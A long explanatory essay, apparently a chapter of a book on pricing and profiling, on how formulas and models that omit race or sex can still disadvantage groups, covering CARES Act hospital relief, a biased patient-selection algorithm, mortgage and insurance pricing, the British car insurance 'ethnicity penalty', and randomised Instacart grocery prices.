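HHS sent out $26 billion on 10 April and $4 billion a week later, to nearly 320,000 providers. It began to distribute another $20 billion on 24 April. Let M be a provider's 2019 income from traditional Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people over 65, and let R be its total revenue. The formulas in HHS's *CARES Act Provider Relief Fund* come to

$$\text{first payment}=\frac{30}{453}\,M\approx 0.066\,M,\qquad \text{second payment}=\frac{50}{2500}\,R-\text{first payment}$$

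The $453 billion is the total that traditional Medicare paid in 2019, and the $2,500 billion is the total revenue of all providers. Together, the two payments usually equaled 2% of a provider's revenue.

An earlier version of the same page, HHS's *CARES Act Provider Relief Fund* (2020), says the department used the data it had "to get the money out the door as quickly as possible". HHS was already paying these providers for treating Medicare patients, so it knew their Medicare revenue and could send most of them money without an application.

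*Distribution of CARES Act Funding Among Hospitals* (Schwartz and Damico, 2020) estimated how much relief money 4,564 hospitals would get. The tenth of hospitals with the largest share of revenue from private insurance got $44,321 per bed, and the tenth with the smallest share got $20,710. Private insurers pay hospitals about twice Medicare's rates on average, so privately insured patients bring in more revenue and, under this formula, brought in more relief. The first group had an operating margin of 4.2%, compared with −9.0% for the second, and spent less of its budget on care that nobody paid for.

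### Equal need, unequal revenue

Revenue measures the care that a hospital provided and somebody paid for. Suppose that n people near a hospital need treatment in a year, that a fraction u of them get it there, and that the hospital receives p on average for each person it treats. Its revenue is

$$R=n\,u\,p$$

Only n measures need. If people stay away from the hospital because they have no insurance, u falls. If their insurer pays less, or if they get fewer tests and operations for the same diagnosis, p falls.

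Two hypothetical hospitals, North and South, are in areas with the same need for care, and each expects to spend an extra $3 million on COVID-19.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People who need treatment | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People treated | 9,000 | 7,500 |
| Average payment per person treated | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Revenue | $180 million | $90 million |
| Relief at 2% of revenue | $3.6 million | $1.8 million |
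| Share of extra COVID-19 costs covered | 120% | 60% |

South gets about half as much relief as North because it treats 83% as many people and receives 60% as much revenue for each (0.83 × 0.6 ≈ 0.5). The formula goes wrong because revenue understates need by a different proportion at different hospitals, and in the United States that proportion varies with race. If it were the same everywhere, the shares would be right, because each hospital's share depends only on its revenue relative to the others'.

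Residential segregation turns the difference between hospitals into a difference between racial groups. If 80% of the white people who need treatment live near North and 80% of the Black people who need it live near South, relief comes to $324 per white person in need and $216 per Black person in need.

The gap arose differently in the delivery example at the beginning, where a higher price could accurately reflect a longer drive from the depot. North's and South's revenue figures are also accurate, but HHS used them as a proxy for need, and they are a worse measure of need for one group than for the other.

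The formula has a reasonable defence, because Congress also wanted to replace lost revenue, and past revenue is a sensible guide to how much a hospital stood to lose. If both hospitals lose 30% of a month's income, North loses $4.5 million and South $2.25 million, and the relief covers 80% of each loss. But once the extra COVID-19 costs are added, the relief covers 48% of North's combined losses and costs and only 34% of South's. How fair the formula looks therefore depends partly on how much of the money was meant to replace lost revenue and how much was meant to pay for treating the sick.

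### What happened in disproportionately Black counties

Pragya Kakani, Amitabh Chandra, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer looked for this problem in a 2020 research letter in the medical journal JAMA. SouthGATV's *Covid-19 relief fund allocation may shortchange Black communities, new research suggests* reports that they compared counties, focusing on those with a higher-than-average share of Black residents. According to Bloomberg's *U.S. Covid Funding Flaw Shortchanges Hospitals in Black Communities*, they used actual payments where they could find them and estimated the rest with the published formula. They measured need by the number of COVID-19 cases, the prevalence of conditions that make the disease more dangerous, and how short of money the hospitals were.

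They then compared the needs of counties that had received similar amounts. If funding had followed need, these counties would have had similar needs regardless of their racial makeup, but the disproportionately Black counties had greater needs. "You shouldn't need to be in worse health to get the same funding," Kakani told Bloomberg. The difference was largest among counties that received a lot of money per resident, according to *Racial Disparities in COVID-19 Hospital Funding*, published by NBER, a US economic research organisation. In an NBER video, Mullainathan said the disparity arises because Black patients typically get less treatment for the same diagnosis and so generate less revenue.

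Communities with more Black residents received more relief money, partly because HHS later sent extra grants to the places the virus had hit hardest. The researchers claim that the extra money was too little for the extra need, although the scheme appears to favour these communities if judged by average payments alone.

There is a statistical catch in comparing needs at equal funding. Suppose funding follows need with random errors that have nothing to do with race, and that both have bell-shaped distributions. If we measure them in the same units, the expected need of a county with funding f is

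$$E[\text{need}\mid f,\text{group}]=\lambda f+(1-\lambda)\,\mu_{\text{group}}$$

Here μ is the average need in the county's group, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is higher when funding follows need more closely. If disproportionately Black counties have greater needs on average, they will have greater needs at any given level of funding, even though the errors are the same for everyone. So the comparison shows that the money followed need poorly, but not, by itself, that revenue understates need more in disproportionately Black counties. The evidence for that comes from what is known about insurance and treatment.

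The Inspector General's office could not repeat the analysis for the first $50 billion because HHS had paid many hospitals through their parent companies, which could divide the money as they liked. The office instead studied about $43 billion in later, targeted payments, using Medicare records to estimate how much went to the hospitals serving each census tract. HHS used different formulas for different payments, so the results allow a rough comparison of the formulas. The last column gives the correlation across rural tracts between the share of Black residents and relief per person.

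| Payments to | Main basis | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with many COVID-19 patients | COVID-19 admissions | 0.286 |
| Safety-net hospitals | Beds and share of low-income patients | 0.234 |
| Rural hospitals | Operating expenses | −0.117 |

A hospital that earns little can't spend much, so expenses have much the same weakness as revenue. Obermeyer made this point to Bloomberg about the rural payments. The correlations are weak and the payments had different purposes, but the pattern is consistent with the choice of measure having mattered. Hispanic residents did worse overall. Rural tracts more than 15% Hispanic got about 16% less per person than those under 5% Hispanic. Outside rural areas, the difference was about 6%.

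*Equity and the uneven distribution of federal COVID-19 relief funds* (2021), a study of 2,709 hospitals, found that hospitals in communities with a very high share of Black residents got more relief than others. But according to Fierce Healthcare, a trade publication, the researchers found that these hospitals would have got substantially less than others without the payments to hospitals that treated many COVID-19 patients.

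### Choosing patients by what they will cost

Obermeyer and Mullainathan had already studied this kind of error in a system that did profile people. American health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for extra help, such as closer attention from a care team. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), which they wrote with two colleagues, examined a widely used example. The software did not use race, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was.

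Black patients had worse access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally sick white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the software automatically selected for extra help, and the researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise this to 46.5%. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved the problem, because the costs themselves were unequal.

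These figures are for the software as it was before the study appeared in October 2019. Its manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The company and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of cost and active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 article, cautions that the original findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's check makes it unlikely that the centre was unusual, but it is not evidence about other companies' products.

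Researchers now call this error *label bias*, in which a model learns to predict a biased substitute for what its users want to know. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* asks developers to check for it when they define a model. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that correcting it in this case, by predicting medical need more directly, improved both accuracy and equity.

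Medical societies have also been removing race from clinical formulas. In 2023, a panel of the American Thoracic Society decided against considering race and ethnicity in diagnosing lung disease, according to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*. Removing race may be right for formulas that misuse it, but it would not have helped here because the software did not use race.

### What HHS could have used instead

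Any formula that can distribute $26 billion in a few weeks will be imperfect. The obvious alternative was to pay hospitals for the COVID-19 patients they treated, and on the day the first money arrived, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2020) asked for extra relief for hospitals in hot spots. But HHS had to ask hospitals for their patient numbers. It received counts up to 10 April from 5,598 hospitals, and on 7 May it began paying $76,975 per admission to the 395 with at least 100 admissions.

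Waiting for better data would therefore have delayed the first money by about four weeks, which could have been dangerous for a hospital running out of cash. Counting admissions also has problems. A hospital with 100 admissions got $7.7 million from this pot and one with 99 got nothing, although the hospitals below the threshold had treated 29% of the reported patients. The count also misses people who were seriously ill but never reached a hospital.

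Speed is a much weaker defence for the second payment. On 24 April HHS automatically sent $9.1 billion to almost 15,000 providers, based on the revenue in accounts they had filed with Medicare. Hospitals' accounts also contained figures on beds and unpaid care, which HHS used in June to identify safety-net hospitals and probably could have used in April. Schwartz and Damico suggested in May that HHS could pay according to the number of patients, or pay more to providers that relied on Medicaid.

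The second payment also widened the differences between hospitals. If traditional Medicare provides 15% of North's revenue and 25% of South's, the first payment is fairly even, at $1.79 million for North and $1.49 million for South. The second is $1.81 million for North and only $0.31 million for South. HHS had a reason to look beyond traditional Medicare, because the first formula ignored income from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the programme. But total revenue also reflects the high prices that private insurers pay.

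If HHS had shared out the second payment in proportion to the number of people each hospital treated, North would have ended up with $2.95 million in total and South with $2.45 million. North would have received 1.2 times as much as South instead of twice as much. This method would have been just as quick if the patient numbers were in the accounts. It would have covered 47% of South's combined costs and losses and 39% of North's, so a mixture of revenue and patient numbers would have come closest to treating the two hospitals alike. It is hard to reject such a mixture as a less discriminatory alternative on grounds of speed.

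Permanent programmes have a similar problem, which an emergency cannot explain. Medicare and Medicaid pay hospitals $24 billion a year to support care for low-income patients, much of it based on how much care those patients use. Schpero and Chatterjee (2022) examined these subsidies in *Structural Racial Disparities in the Allocation of Disproportionate Share Hospital Payments*. Counties with the largest shares of Black residents received $9 per resident from the Medicare programme and $52 from the Medicaid programme, compared with $4 and $20 elsewhere, according to Healthcare Finance News. But among counties with the same funding, those with the largest shares of Black residents had more unpaid hospital care and greater health-related disadvantage.

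GAO's *Provider Relief Fund* notes that Congress cancelled the fund's uncommitted money in June 2023, so HHS can no longer use it to correct the first payments. The Inspector General's office advised HHS to plan for the next emergency and to discuss with Congress what authority it would need in order to consider health disparities as well as speed.

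## Credit and insurance prices computed without race or sex

Lenders and insurers make detailed predictions about each customer, but the law often forbids them to use race or sex. Like the American software that chose patients for extra care, their models profile people without using these attributes. Researchers can delete inputs from such a model and measure how the gap between groups changes, so credit and insurance provide good evidence of the effects of removing information.

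### A simulated mortgage lender

Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, tried this with a simulated lender. They started from records of 1990 mortgage applications in the Boston area, which include each applicant's race and the results of a follow-up survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. The records show which applications were approved but not which borrowers later defaulted, so they estimated default risks from the approvals and adjusted them to match realistic overall default rates. They then generated simulated borrowers with about 50 variables each, trained a model on 2,000 of them, and tested it on another 2,000.

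The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The lender sets its prices to cover expected losses, so borrowers with higher predicted risk pay more. When the model could use race, its predictions differed between white, Black and Hispanic borrowers. Much of this difference remained when the model could not use race. Gillis and Spiess also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, which reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

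The first result is unsurprising, because Gillis and Spiess assumed that race has no effect on default beyond that of the other variables. With enough data, a good model would give race no weight even if it were an input. The predictions differ because the groups differ in other ways that matter for default, such as income. Removing ten of those variables helps only partly, because the other forty or so together contain much of the same information.

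Because the simulation starts from approvals, if Boston's banks turned down creditworthy Black applicants in 1990, it would treat those applicants as likely to default. This is the same label bias found in the patient software. Gillis and Spiess use the exercise to illustrate methods, not to measure real lending.

A regulator who tried to close a gap between racial groups by banning the variable that seemed responsible would probably achieve little. Gillis and Spiess used the lasso, a method that keeps only the variables most useful for prediction, on ten samples from the same simulated population. The lasso selected noticeably different variables each time, but its predictions for each racial group stayed much the same.

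The gap also depends on who the customers are. Gillis and Spiess applied one prediction rule to borrowers in Suffolk County, which includes the more urban parts of the Boston area, and to borrowers in more rural parts. Predicted risk was very similar across racial groups in the rural parts but quite different in Suffolk County. They therefore propose a "discrimination stress test", in which a regulator runs every lender's pricing rule on the same set of hypothetical borrowers before the lender uses it. The regulator would keep the exact set secret so that lenders could not adjust their models to pass.

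### How leaving out race can widen a gap

Gillis and Spiess argue that removing race can even widen the gap if another input measures one group less accurately. Their example is credit scores that ignore, or count less favourably, loans from lenders that minority borrowers use more often.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 borrowers, half with a 5% risk of default and half with a 10% risk, so the average risk is 7.5% in both groups. A credit agency gives a high score to all the safer borrowers in group A but to only half of the safer borrowers in group B, because it can't see the other half's loans. All the riskier borrowers get a low score.

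| Predicted risk of default | High score | Low score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind model, group A | 5% | 9% | 7% |
| Blind model, group B | 5% | 9% | 8% |
| Model that knows the group, A | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Model that knows the group, B | 5% | 8.3% | 7.5% |

The blind model averages the default rates of everyone with a low score, including 25 safer borrowers from group B, and predicts 9%. More of group B's borrowers have low scores, so the group's average prediction is a percentage point higher, although the two groups are equally likely to default. A model that includes group membership can remove the gap by giving a low score less weight for members of B. But this would use a protected characteristic to set individual prices, which American credit law restricts. It would be better for the agency to record the missing loans.

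### What online lenders charge

In both of these examples the lender charges only for expected losses. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) looked for differences in real American mortgage rates that default risk could not explain. Lenders sell many mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that take over the risk of default and charge a fee for it. If the fee is the same for two borrowers, the lender has no default-related reason to charge one of them a higher rate.

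Black and Latino borrowers nevertheless paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Bartlett and colleagues estimated the cost at more than $450 million a year. In an earlier version, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) estimated it at $765 million, with rates 7.9 basis points higher on mortgages to buy a home and 3.6 higher on refinancing. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so these differences come to about $237 and $108 a year on a $300,000 loan.

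Online lenders rely on algorithms and rarely meet their customers, but their disparities were no smaller than other lenders' on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency, their disparities were smaller only on loans issued from 2009 to 2015 and on refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Prejudice in face-to-face meetings therefore can't fully explain the disparities.

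Perhaps lenders charge more where borrowers compare fewer offers, much as Staples charged more where customers had no other shop nearby. That would be harder to justify than charging for risk, because the extra interest would not cover any extra losses.

### The mathematics of a blind insurance price

Sex or ethnicity may be statistically related to insurance claims even among customers who are alike in every way the insurer records. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) show in *Insurance Pricing* how the trait can then affect a price calculated without it.

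Let x be the information an insurer may use, such as the customer's area, and let d be the protected characteristic. Let m(x,d) be the expected cost of claims for someone with both. An insurer that ignores d will charge the average cost of all its customers with the same x:

$$m(x)=\sum_d m(x,d)\,P(d\mid x)$$

Here P(d|x) is the proportion of customers with information x who belong to group d. The insurer doesn't need to calculate this sum or know that the groups exist, because any model that accurately predicts claims from x will produce the same figure. The price still depends on the protected characteristic because P(d|x) changes with x.

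To correct this, Lindholm and colleagues replace P(d|x) with weights that are the same for every customer:

$$m^*(x)=\sum_d m(x,d)\,P^*(d)$$

A natural choice for P*(d) is each group's share of all the insurer's customers.

Suppose a customer from group A costs an insurer €100 a year and one from group B costs €200, wherever they live. The insurer has equal numbers of customers in two areas. Group A makes up 80% of customers in area 1 and 30% in area 2, or 55% overall.

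| | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind price | 0.8 × €100 + 0.2 × €200 = €120 | 0.3 × €100 + 0.7 × €200 = €170 |
| Corrected price | 0.55 × €100 + 0.45 × €200 = €145 | 0.55 × €100 + 0.45 × €200 = €145 |

Under the blind price, customers in area 2 pay €50 more only because more of their neighbours belong to group B. A member of group A who lives there pays €170 but costs the insurer €100. On average, members of A pay about €134 and members of B about €159. The corrected price removes this €25 gap without changing the insurer's total income.

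The correction raises the price by €25 for everyone in area 1, including members of group B. An insurer would also find it hard to make the change alone, because a rival could charge €130 in area 1 and still make a profit. The first insurer would then be left with customers in area 2, who cost €170 on average and pay €145. A rule that bound all insurers would prevent this.

### Why the groups may still pay different averages

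Now suppose that cars in area 2 are stolen more often, which adds €60 to the cost of insuring each customer there. The corrected price keeps this difference, because it would exist even if both areas had the same mix of groups.

| Prices in euros | Area 1 | Area 2 | Average for A | Average for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind price | 120 | 230 | 150.0 | 205.6 | 55.6 |
| Corrected price | 145 | 205 | 161.4 | 191.7 | 30.3 |

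The correction again takes about €25 off the gap, and the remaining €30 comes from theft. The insurer could remove that €30 only by ignoring a real difference in costs. Lindholm and colleagues likewise object to demographic parity because it would stop insurers from charging smokers more if one group smokes more than another.

In *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024), the same researchers propose separate measures for the two problems. For proxy discrimination, they look for the closest price list that uses fixed weights, and measure how much of the variation in actual prices it fails to reproduce:

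$$PD=\frac{\min_{c,v}E\Bigl[\bigl(p(X)-c-\sum_d v_d\,m(X,d)\bigr)^2\Bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(p(X))},\qquad v_d\ge 0,\quad \sum_d v_d\le 1$$

Here p is the price, c is a constant and the v's are the fixed weights. PD is 1 for the blind price in the first example, where proxying accounts for the whole difference between the areas. In the second example, fixed weights can reproduce €60 of the €110 difference, so PD is (50/110)², or about 0.21. PD is 0 for the corrected price.

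The other measure is the share of the variance in prices that lies between groups rather than within them. In the second example, the gap fell from €56 with the blind price to €30 with the corrected one, but the share is about 0.25 for both because the spread of prices shrank in proportion. An auditor who relied on the share alone would conclude that the correction had achieved nothing, so it makes sense to report the gap as well.

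Proxy discrimination in this sense requires that the permitted information be related to the protected characteristic, and that the characteristic still be related to cost among people with the same permitted information. Gillis and Spiess's simulation is designed so that the second condition does not hold. With all the variables included, an ideal blind price would equal the corrected price, and the whole racial gap would be of the same kind as the €30 that comes from theft.

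Removing variables can change that. If a lender stops using income, and income differs by race, race begins to help predict default among borrowers who otherwise look alike. The remaining variables can then start to serve as proxies for race. Removing variables may therefore reduce the gap between groups while introducing proxy discrimination.

### Measuring the effect of each input

A regulator may want to know how much of an input's effect on the price comes from proxying. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, separate the two effects by letting x appear twice:

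$$\nu(x,x')=\sum_d m(x,d)\,P(d\mid x')$$

The first argument of ν, x, determines the expected costs, and the second, x′, determines only the mix of groups. When the two are equal, ν is the blind price. Changing x alone gives the direct effect, and changing x′ alone gives the proxy effect. In the theft example, moving from area 1 to area 2 raises the blind price by €110, of which €60 is the direct effect and €50 is the proxy effect.

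For an input that varies continuously, such as age, Abootalebi and colleagues use derivatives. If h(x) is the probability that a customer with information x is a woman, the proxy effect is

$$h'(x)\,\bigl[m(x,\text{woman})-m(x,\text{man})\bigr]$$

This is large only if the input says a lot about sex and the expected costs of women and men differ.

They first applied the method to records of 100,000 motor policies used in a 2015 pricing competition. Women's expected claims for material damage were about 33% lower than those of men with the same other characteristics. Older customers were slightly less likely to be women, so in a price computed without sex, an extra year of age serves as weak evidence that the driver is a man. Their estimates imply that, where a man's expected claims are €100, this indirect effect adds about 8 cents to the price for an extra year at age 40. The direct effect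 of age was much larger throughout.

As a check, they made the relationship between age and sex about ten times as strong in an artificial version of the data. The proxy effects also became about ten times as large, so the method responds to stronger proxying, but the direct effect of age still dominated.

The second dataset contained 172,559 insurance records with eleven other characteristics, whose meaning the insurer had hidden. For 1,000 customers, Abootalebi and colleagues changed one characteristic at a time and recalculated the price. The median direct effect was 9.6% of the average premium, and the median proxy effect was 0.24%.

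Proxying did not always work against the group with higher costs. Women in this dataset had about 7.7% more claims than otherwise similar men. One category was more common among women but associated with far fewer claims. The blind price gave people in that category slightly too small a reduction because they were more likely to be women. Here proxying narrowed the price difference between the sexes.

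These results concern sex and come from fairly simple models applied to two sets of policies. Abootalebi and colleagues warn against generalising from them and note that other researchers have found strong proxying of ethnicity in a motor insurance portfolio.

### Insurance after the ban on pricing by sex

European insurers have had to live with a rule of this kind since the Test-Achats case. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an exception that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) expresses the rule as an equation:

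$$p(x,\text{man})=p(x,\text{woman})$$

A woman and a man with the same other characteristics must pay the same price.

The first portfolio in Abootalebi and colleagues' study shows roughly how such a ban affects premiums. Suppose an insurer charges men €100 and women €67 for otherwise identical policies, and 37% of its customers are women. To bring in the same money with a single price, it would have to charge about €88. Women would then pay 31% more and men 12% less. The ban equalises premiums for otherwise identical customers by making the group that is cheaper to insure subsidise the other.

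Average premiums for women and men can still differ after the ban, since they may not own the same cars or drive the same distances. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling allow insurers to keep using true risk factors that are correlated with sex. A proxy that is useful only because it reveals sex is hard to call a true risk factor, so *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration* goes too far when it concludes from the guidelines that insurers may still use proxies as substitutes for sex. Engine size would count as a true risk factor if powerful cars cause more damage whoever drives them, but a list of magazine subscriptions probably would not.

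The small proxy effects in the two portfolios suggest that insurers using only ordinary rating factors could reproduce little of the old difference between women's and men's prices. In the second portfolio, a model predicting customers' sex from the other eleven characteristics was right only 58% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

Insurers with richer data might be better at inferring protected traits, even unintentionally. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns about models that a firm trains on outside data and then reuses for many insurance tasks. These models summarise a customer as a long list of numbers, which may make it easier to infer a trait that the insurer has deleted from its records. The paper proposes that insurers record, for each use, which protected traits someone could infer from those numbers and what restrictions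 apply.

### Ethnicity and car insurance in Britain

The best-documented dispute about ethnicity concerns British car insurance. In March 2022 the consumer charity Citizens Advice reported on the insurance costs of 18,000 people who had come to it for debt help the year before. People of colour paid on average £250 a year more than white people, and the difference remained after the charity accounted for gender, age and income.

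The charity also commissioned 649 test quotes in eight postcodes for six invented customers, keeping most of their details the same. Quotes were at least £280 higher in postcodes where most residents were people of colour. As in the ride-fare and delivery examples, everyone in these postcodes faced the higher price, whatever their ethnicity. Citizens Advice estimated that 26% of people of colour in England lived in affected areas, compared with 2% of white people.

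It called the difference an "ethnicity penalty" and said that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not explain it. In one low-crime area where most residents were people of colour, the average quote was more than double that in a largely white area with much more crime. However, eight postcodes are too few to separate the effect of ethnicity from the effects of four risk factors. The charity's summary, *Discriminatory pricing*, calls the research exploratory.

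A year later, *Discriminatory Pricing* (Hann, Lynn and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis for Citizens Advice with about 15,000 people the charity had helped in 2022. After adjustment for age, gender and income, people of colour paid £864 a year and white people £616. Black people paid the most, at £910. The adjusted model explained only about 20% of the variation in what people paid, which is unsurprising because it did not include their cars, driving records or claims.

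Insurers replied that they base their prices on risk. James Dalton of the Association of British Insurers told The Independent that insurers never use ethnicity to set prices, and that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode pay the same premium if all other rating factors are the same. Direct Line, a large insurer, said much the same in Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance*, and added that names suggesting different ethnic backgrounds don't affect the premium. Insurers also said that an area's claims history is a key factor in their prices.

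If this is right, insurers are not treating individuals worse because of their ethnicity. But every blind price has the property Dalton described. In the first insurance example, members of A and B in area 2 both pay €170, but that price depends on how many members of B live there. Hann and colleagues argued that the difference may be indirect discrimination under the British Equality Act, so insurers must justify their pricing or reduce the difference.

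### Six million policies

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, had claims data that Citizens Advice lacked. It published its findings in December 2025, as Croucher (2025) reported in *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates*. Its research note, *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, covers 6.1 million policies from 2019 to early 2024. The insurers that supplied the data had 57% of the market.

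The insurers did not record customers' ethnicity, so Barakov and colleagues matched each policy to census figures for an area of roughly 1,000 to 3,000 residents. They then compared premiums, holding constant the insurer's own estimate of the policy's expected claims costs, the customer's age group, whether the area was urban or rural, the insurer, the type of policy, and how long the customer had held the policy. Together, these factors explained about 83% of the variation in premiums, measured on a logarithmic scale.

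Average premiums were much higher in areas with more minority residents, but so were expected claims costs. The table shows the average premium in some of the areas studied, and the part of it that the model linked only to the area's ethnic makeup.

| Place | Minority share of residents | Average premium | Unexplained part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 (1.1%) |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 (2.4%) |
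| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 (3.5%) |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 (3.1%) |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 (4.5%) |

In Luton the FCA found a difference of almost £300 before the adjustment, close to what Citizens Advice had found. The two organisations disagreed about the cause, and the FCA's evidence on that is much better.

Reynolds, an FCA director, says in *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity* that the regulator does not know what causes the remaining difference, and probably cannot know. Insurers may spread their fixed costs unevenly, or charge more where they have too few customers to estimate risk well. Some may set prices using factors that their estimates of claims costs leave out, such as motoring convictions.

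The expected costs could be wrong, so Barakov and colleagues compared them with what insurers paid out. Both rose with an area's minority share. Expected costs exceeded actual costs by a fairly constant amount, except in the tenth of areas with the highest minority shares, where the excess was slightly larger. The larger excess might mean insurers overestimate claims there, but a few extreme values produced most of the difference, and some claims were probably still unsettled. More than half of the figures for actual claims were missing or zero, which made them unusable in the main analysis.

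Citizens Advice has since largely accepted the result. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, it said the FCA had found that risk largely explained the price differences (Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up, dated 6 July 2026*, 2026). But it was disappointed that no action had followed to help people with high premiums, and that its proposal for vouchers for low-income households had not progressed. Reynolds argues instead for reducing the cost of claims, which would lower premiums without requiring anyone else to pay more.

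### What claims costs cannot reveal

The FCA's analysis is good evidence that insurers do not add a large mark-up in minority areas. It is much weaker evidence about proxy discrimination, because it controls for expected claims cost, which is itself predicted without using race.

The first insurance example shows why. Claims average €120 in area 1 and €170 in area 2, and the insurer charges exactly those amounts. A study that held expected claims costs constant would find no unexplained price difference, although the whole €50 difference comes from proxying. Holding actual claims constant instead would not help, because in each area they average the same as expected claims.

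The averages would also be the same if ethnicity had nothing to do with costs and every customer cost €120 in area 1 and €170 in area 2 because of traffic and theft. In that case, the right correction would be different.

| | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims | €120 | €170 |
| Corrected price if group B costs more everywhere | €145 | €145 |
| Corrected price if area 2 costs more for everyone | €120 | €170 |

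For Britain, the explanation in the last row seems more likely to account for most of the difference. Heavy traffic and theft raise everyone's costs in cities, where people from ethnic minorities are more likely to live. Proxying would matter only if people of different ethnicities had different claims costs even with the same car, address and driving record. That could happen if, say, one group drove further and insurers did not record mileage accurately. If the last row is right, discrimination-free pricing would do little for drivers in Luton, because it keeps price differences caused by the area itself.

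### Why detecting a proxy requires the protected trait

Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing which customers belong to which group and what each of them cost. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a simple test. An auditor first estimates how cost varies with area, then adds the protected characteristic to the regression and checks whether the effect of area changes. If area alone drove costs, the effect would stay the same. In the first insurance example, the effect would fall from €50 to zero, and in the theft example from €110 to €60.

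The paper suggests this test as a way to meet a requirement of New York's insurance regulator, which expects insurers to show that their data do not serve as proxies that may result in unlawful discrimination. Another test measures how well the permitted data predict the protected characteristic. It is easier to run because it needs no model of costs, but it can show only that proxying is possible, not how much it changes the price. Both tests require knowing the protected characteristic of at least some customers.

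American regulators instead relied on estimates of race in a series of cases against car-loan companies, starting with Ally Bank in 2013. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) notes that several new insurance rules also allow such estimates, and that earlier research found they can distort the results. An estimate based only on address would be useless for the British question, because everyone in an area would have the same estimated probability of belonging to each group and the auditor could not separate the effect of ethnicity from that of the area.

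Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that collecting protected data raises privacy concerns, and customers might reasonably refuse to give such data to an insurer.

To ease these concerns, a regulator could survey a sample of policyholders itself, match their answers to their claims, and give insurers only the results. The sample would have to be large, because most drivers make no claim in a given year. At about five claims per 100 policies a year, the rate in the second dataset Abootalebi and colleagues used, the survey would need at least 30,000 drivers from each group to reliably detect a 10% difference in claim rates. That would be difficult for a small insurer but possible for a regulator that has already collected data on millions of policies.

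## Random grocery prices and the laws against pricing from personal data

Insurers can usually name some fact about a customer or an area that explains a higher premium. In September 2025, volunteers in the United States found differences in grocery prices. The company says it chose at random who would see the higher price, and if that is right, no such fact explains the differences. The discovery caused an outcry. Several states now have laws against setting prices from personal data, most of them passed since then. But a random price uses no profile, which makes it a useful comparison with the other cases.

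### The same basket from the same shop

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes the investigation, which the think tank ran with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the non-profit news organisation More Perfect Union. They studied Instacart, a platform Americans use to order from supermarkets. In each of five tests, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from one shop into their online baskets at the same time, took screenshots of the prices and left without buying. They chose collection, or gave the shop's address for delivery, so that distance could not affect the price. Of the 437 people who sent in prices, 193 had complete and correct screenshots.

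About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest difference was 23%. Basket totals varied by about 7%. At a Safeway in Seattle, 8% of shoppers saw a box of crackers at $3.99, another 8% saw it at $4.31, 22% at $4.69 and 62% at $4.89. In one test, 14 people sitting together in a conference room in Washington, D.C., still saw different prices, so the shoppers' own locations can't fully explain the differences.

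Instacart told the investigators that it randomly assigned customers to price groups by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. Gardner and Gedye (2026), in *Same Cart Different Price*, a presentation with the same title as the report, give some reason to doubt this. They point out that patents held by Instacart and its pricing subsidiary, Eversight, mention age, gender, income and purchase history. Instacart replied that patents use broad language to keep options open, which is plausible, and a patent is weak evidence of what a company does.

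The prices themselves are better evidence. The investigators compared them by shoppers' age, race, gender and income, and found only small differences that could easily be due to chance. If basket totals had a standard deviation of 3%, comparing two equal halves of the 193 shoppers would reliably detect a difference of about 1.2%. Comparing a group of 20 with the other 173 would reliably detect only a difference of about 2% or more. The result therefore makes a large difference by race or gender unlikely, but doesn't rule out a small one. The volunteers were also comfortable with technology and not representative of the country, so the tests might have missed a pricing rule aimed at people unlike them.

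Gardner and Gedye use the heading "systematic discrimination" for the finding that 74% of products had several prices. The phrase can only mean discrimination between individuals, since the investigation found no group that paid more. Even economists might not call this discrimination. Albrecht, in *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination*, distinguishes randomised tests from practices such as student discounts because the two have different causes and call for different policies.

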